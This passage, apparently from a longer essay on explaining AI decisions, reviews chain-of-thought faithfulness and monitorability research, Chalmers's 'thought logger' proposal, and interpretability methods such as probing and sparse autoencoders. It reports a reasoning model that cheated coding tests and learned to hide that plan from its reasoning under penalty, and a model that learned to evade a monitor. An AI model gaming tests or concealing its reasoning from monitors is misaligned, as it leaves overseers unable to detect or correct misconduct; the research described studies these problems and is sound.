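The assumption isn't safe for language models, which can give misleading reasons without ulterior motives if training rewards the wrong thing. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that was learning to program and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for writing such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. They hadn't trained it to conceal anything on purpose, but the penalty meant it earned more reward by hiding its plans than by stating them.

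Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that nobody yet knows how faithfulness in that setting relates to faithfulness when a model has such an incentive. A model used in a prisoner's case might or might not have one. If a company trained the model to give reasons that courts accept, the training would reward acceptable reasons whether or not they were true.

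Written reasoning remains valuable for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is a lower standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning only has to contain enough clues to reveal a particular kind of misconduct, even if the rest is inaccurate. However, reasoning that seems faithful may still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor.

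Recent findings suggest that visible reasoning will reveal less as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some design changes increase what models can do without written reasoning, and later stages of training can increase their control over it. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. At the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

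Both reports measure how much people could find out if a model misbehaved, and neither shows that models are trying to deceive anyone. Being able to find out matters because, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out, developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and recent incidents show that they sometimes don't.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. It also strengthened the link between reasoning and answers in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, the method doesn't reward a model for describing its internal process correctly.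 The schoolbook account of addition is as informative about the answer 95 as any explanation could be, even if the model reached 95 another way.

### Chalmers on finding beliefs inside a network

If a model's statements about itself can't be trusted, people might look for its beliefs and goals directly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers do this by examining the network's internals. The resulting explanations would have the folk-psychological form that Zerilli favours, but whether they were correct would depend on the system's internal states as well as its behaviour.

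The proposal concerns propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it, wanting it or thinking it 25 percent likely. Chalmers argues that an explanation needs both parts. Someone who finds that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are active doesn't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. A system might believe that members of a group are often refused loans, or it might have that as its goal, and a rejected applicant would have a very different complaint in each case.

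Chalmers's central challenge is to build a "thought logger", a program that takes a full description of a network's computations and lists the network's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move will win, held with 80 percent confidence, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A better log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it (Chalmers calls this "reason logging") or to the mechanisms responsible for it.

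In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a program attributes much the same goals and beliefs to it, but infers them from the board. Chalmers places Dennett in a tradition that interprets agents by their behaviour. Chalmers himself follows David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out a person's beliefs and desires if we knew all the physical facts about them. For a neural network, we can come close to knowing the equivalent facts. The two approaches can differ on the two imaginary networks that agree on every defendant's score, although only one first estimates the defendant's race. The intentional stance attributes the same beliefs to both networks, whereas a thought log could record a belief about the defendant's race for only one.

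To write such a log, researchers need a way to tell what an internal state represents. Philosophers have mostly relied on two principles. The information principle holds that a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. The use principle holds that a state represents cats if it leads the system to act in ways appropriate to cats. Chalmers thinks neither principle is enough alone, and he considers how four existing methods apply them.

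Causal tracing looks for the internal activity that a language model uses to recall a fact. For example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers scramble the activity produced by the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives this answer, then restore the original activity in one place at a time to find where this brings the answer back. By editing the model there, they can make it complete the sentence with "Rome" and even generate advice for tourists to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences, so the edit doesn't seem to have changed a belief in the full sense.

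Probing relies mainly on the information carried by a network's internal activity. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers to read the position from its internal activity, for example whether there was a black tile on a certain square. They also tested whether the network used this information by changing the activity from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of the board. However, the researchers needed a separate probe for each proposition, and they could train the probes only because they knew where the tiles were. Nobody has such a record for most of what a language model might believe.

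Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find things they didn't think to look for. These networks rewrite a model's activity in terms of features, like those in attribution graphs. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time, and researchers could interpret just under half of them. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Features like this mostly correspond to concepts, so we could learn from a list of them what a model's activity is about, but not what the model believes about it.

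A chain of thought already comes in whole sentences and may state goals and probabilities. If it were accurate, it would be a thought log that the model wrote by itself. Chalmers objects that chains of thought are often unfaithful and probably omit important attitudes. They're also of no use for a system that doesn't reason in writing. Researchers could train such a system to report its internal states, but they would then need another way to check the reports, which is the problem thought logging was supposed to solve.

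### What stands in the way of a thought log

Most of these methods find states that resemble beliefs, but none can yet dependably find goals. This would be a minor gap for Zerilli's risk tools, because everyone knows what they are for. But when a language model may be giving misleading reasons, people most need to know its goal.

Looking inside a network also doesn't remove the ambiguity found in explanations from outside it. In the invented prison where everyone under 25 lives in one wing, suppose a network uses the wing and never receives anyone's age. A probe trained on real prisoners to detect "under 25" would always succeed, because the network's activity for that wing would occur for exactly the prisoners under 25. Switching off that activity would remove the flag, so the state would also pass a test of whether the network uses it. The log would then record "this prisoner is under 25"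 when the network had represented only the wing. To find the mistake, researchers would have to try a prisoner whose age and wing didn't match, just as they would if they had tested only the outputs.

Chalmers discusses several other obstacles. There is no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, and most philosophers think that the content depends partly on the system's surroundings, which a description of the network leaves out. A complete log may also be impossible, because anyone who believes that it's raining arguably also believes that it's raining or Paris is in France, and so on without end. A logger would have to record only the active or important attitudes, and someone would have to decide which those are. Chalmers expects the work to take decades and concedes that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade a thought logger.

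Chalmers is less troubled by the objection that machines have no beliefs. He says researchers can define broader attitudes that don't require a mind, in the sense that a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. This lets the research go ahead, but it doesn't answer Graff, who denies that such states amount to reasons. Chalmers also defends the approach against people who would rather describe the algorithm. He accepts that an algorithmic description will often predict better, but thinks it may be too hard to understand and may not explain why the system acted as it did.

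### Reading internal activity out in words

Since Chalmers's paper, researchers have tried to get language models to describe internal activity in plain language. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of explanations from other interpretability methods. In their main experiment, they fed a model internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, each as if it were a word, and trained the model to describe what each feature responds to. If a feature was active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

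On features outside the training set, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained in this way scored 76 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions matched the reference ones, while an untrained copy scored 40. Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, scored 70 after the same training, and a much larger Llama model scored at most 74. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals.

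However, Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model under study, scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that this isn't quite self-explanation, because training changed the copy that gave the descriptions but not the model it described. And a score of 76 measures agreement with reference descriptions that are only a rough guide to what the features do. When another model used them to predict how active a feature would be, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.43 with the feature's real activity.

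The wider evidence on privileged access is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that models can sometimes tell when researchers have inserted a concept into their internal activity, even without being trained to do so. But it also describes a study in which models predicted their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their outputs are) no better than that of other models. This suggests that they were drawing on general knowledge about language models instead of observing themselves.

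These descriptions fall far short of a thought log, because a description such as "city names" gives a concept without a proposition or an attitude. They also do little to bring a complete explanation closer, since Li and colleagues used a set of about 131,000 features per layer, and nobody could read descriptions of them all. They come closer to process fidelity than ordinary self-explanations do, because researchers can compare them with what happens inside the network. Their language is simple, but they aren't written for decision subjects. Chalmers likewise says he is concerned with explanation for theorists and leaves explanation for patients and other affected people to a separate project, though he thinks a log of reasons could help ordinary people too.

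Another experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to what a prisoner could use. They trained models to state whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change an answer. A parole model with that ability could report that its rating would have been low without the officer's remark. This short report would identify something the prisoner could contest, and a court could check the report by deleting the remark and rerunning the model.
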